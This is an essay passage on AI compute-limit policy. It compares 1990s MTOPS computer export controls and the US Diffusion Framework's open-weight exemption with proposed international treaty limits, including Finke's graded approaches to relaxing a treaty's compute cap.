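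Following open-weight models makes sense for an export rule, because keeping a closed model from a foreign buyer achieves little if the buyer can download a better one for free. But the rule would have let any developer, including a Chinese company, loosen American controls by publishing a large enough model. It also didn't depend on whether the published model was safe. If an open-weight model could help people make biological weapons, its publication would still have freed closed models that could do the same. If a treaty used this rule, a single illegal publication could remove its limit.

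In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the main licensing requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, so the moving line was never tested in practice.

### Computer export controls in the 1990s

The US government faced much the same problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of fast computers. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the government raised the threshold to 1,500. From 1996 it sorted countries into tiers. The table shows the speeds above which exporters needed a licence to ship to the third tier, which included China, Russia and India.

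| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, mostly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough to fall under the controls.

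The 1995 limits drew on a Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, who argued that a useful limit has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers the government can no longer control, because manufacturers sell them in large numbers through many dealers or because buyers can get them from other countries. The upper bound is the speed needed for important military work, such as designing nuclear weapons or simulating how submarines move through water. If the lower bound reaches the speed a given military use requires, export controls no longer prevent that use.

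The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, criticised how the executive branch used this approach. In 1998 it found that the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence that the computers in question were uncontrollable, and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them. In 2000 it called the control system ineffective, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that was faster than any machine the limit would let them import. It also considered MTOPS outdated, and the government replaced it with a different measure of speed in 2006.

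In effect, the government knew the lower bound well, since anyone could see what shops were selling, but neglected the upper one. A regulator who raises an AI line whenever models become more common risks making the same mistake. The Diffusion Framework's exemption also used only a lower bound, because it was based on what people could already download and took no account of what they could do with it.

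However, the comparison with AI training fails in several ways. The upper bound was knowable in the 1990s, at least in principle, because American weapons designers could report how fast a computer they needed, but nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent model would need. The upper bound for computers was also fairly stable, although better software lowered it somewhat. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls at least severalfold a year on most estimates, so if an AI line rose with the market, each increase would concede more capability than the last.

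MTOPS also measured speed, whereas a training line measures total compute, which slow chips can accumulate too, so enforcing it depends on knowing where the chips are and what they are used for. A treaty might track chips better than the export controls did, because few companies can make advanced AI chips and inspectors could monitor the chips after they are sold. The lower bound would then depend partly on how much monitoring governments accept. Under MIRI's rules, it would be the amount of training someone could do on 16 H100s before being detected.

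The export controls restricted foreign buyers, and American manufacturers lobbied to relax them because they were losing sales. A treaty would also restrict a government's own companies and laboratories, so the government would have more reasons to want a higher limit.

### When to relax a treaty limit

Most of the drafts cover imposing a limit in far more detail than lifting it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how to lift the limit under a treaty like MIRI's, signed by China and the NATO countries. Finke calls any condition for raising the compute limit a "relaxation condition" and expects several gradual increases rather than a single exit.

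Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and it could end. They mainly covered how long they would last and how a dissatisfied country could leave. Such departures have caused trouble. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and many countries still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

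Finke grades seven approaches by how accurately they track the risk, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and how well similar terms have worked before. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by freedom.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | medium | high | low | medium |
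| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No serious AI incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A single global AI project | medium | high | low | low |
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Agree on conditions later | not graded | not graded | high | medium |

Preparedness means both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only approach with high accuracy, but nobody knows exactly what to require. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, though governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter. A treaty could instead require a specific result, such as a capable model that skilled testers can't get to produce harmful output. Finke doesn't yet recommend any of these tests and thinks none would be sufficient alone.

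The grade for incidents looks too high. Finke points out that a country that wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. More importantly, a few years without incidents from weak models are poor evidence about stronger ones.

Finke recommends deferring the question. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes human control. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Deferring makes sense because governments would know more by then, including how the limit had affected safety research. But companies that expected the treaty to expire could spend its last year or two preparing very large training runs.

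Countries could also withdraw with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty buying enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond. The notice period is a third of the one in MIRI's draft, and Finke doesn't require a departing country to surrender its chips. The shorter period makes the treaty easier to sign and to abandon. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

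The plan has a weakness that comes from treating a rise in the number as the only way to relax the limit. Finke acknowledges that better methods and data would keep improving models under a compute limit, but proposes no schedule for lowering it. If methods improved threefold a year despite the treaty, then after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that takes

10^24 × 3^5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

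with the methods of the day it was signed. The limit would have become more than 200 times looser before the new organisation's conditions took effect.

The two drafts also have opposite results when governments can't agree. MIRI's treaty has no end date, so a government can keep the limit by refusing to raise it. Finke's expires unless governments agree on conditions or an extension, so a government that wants to resume large training runs only has to refuse both.
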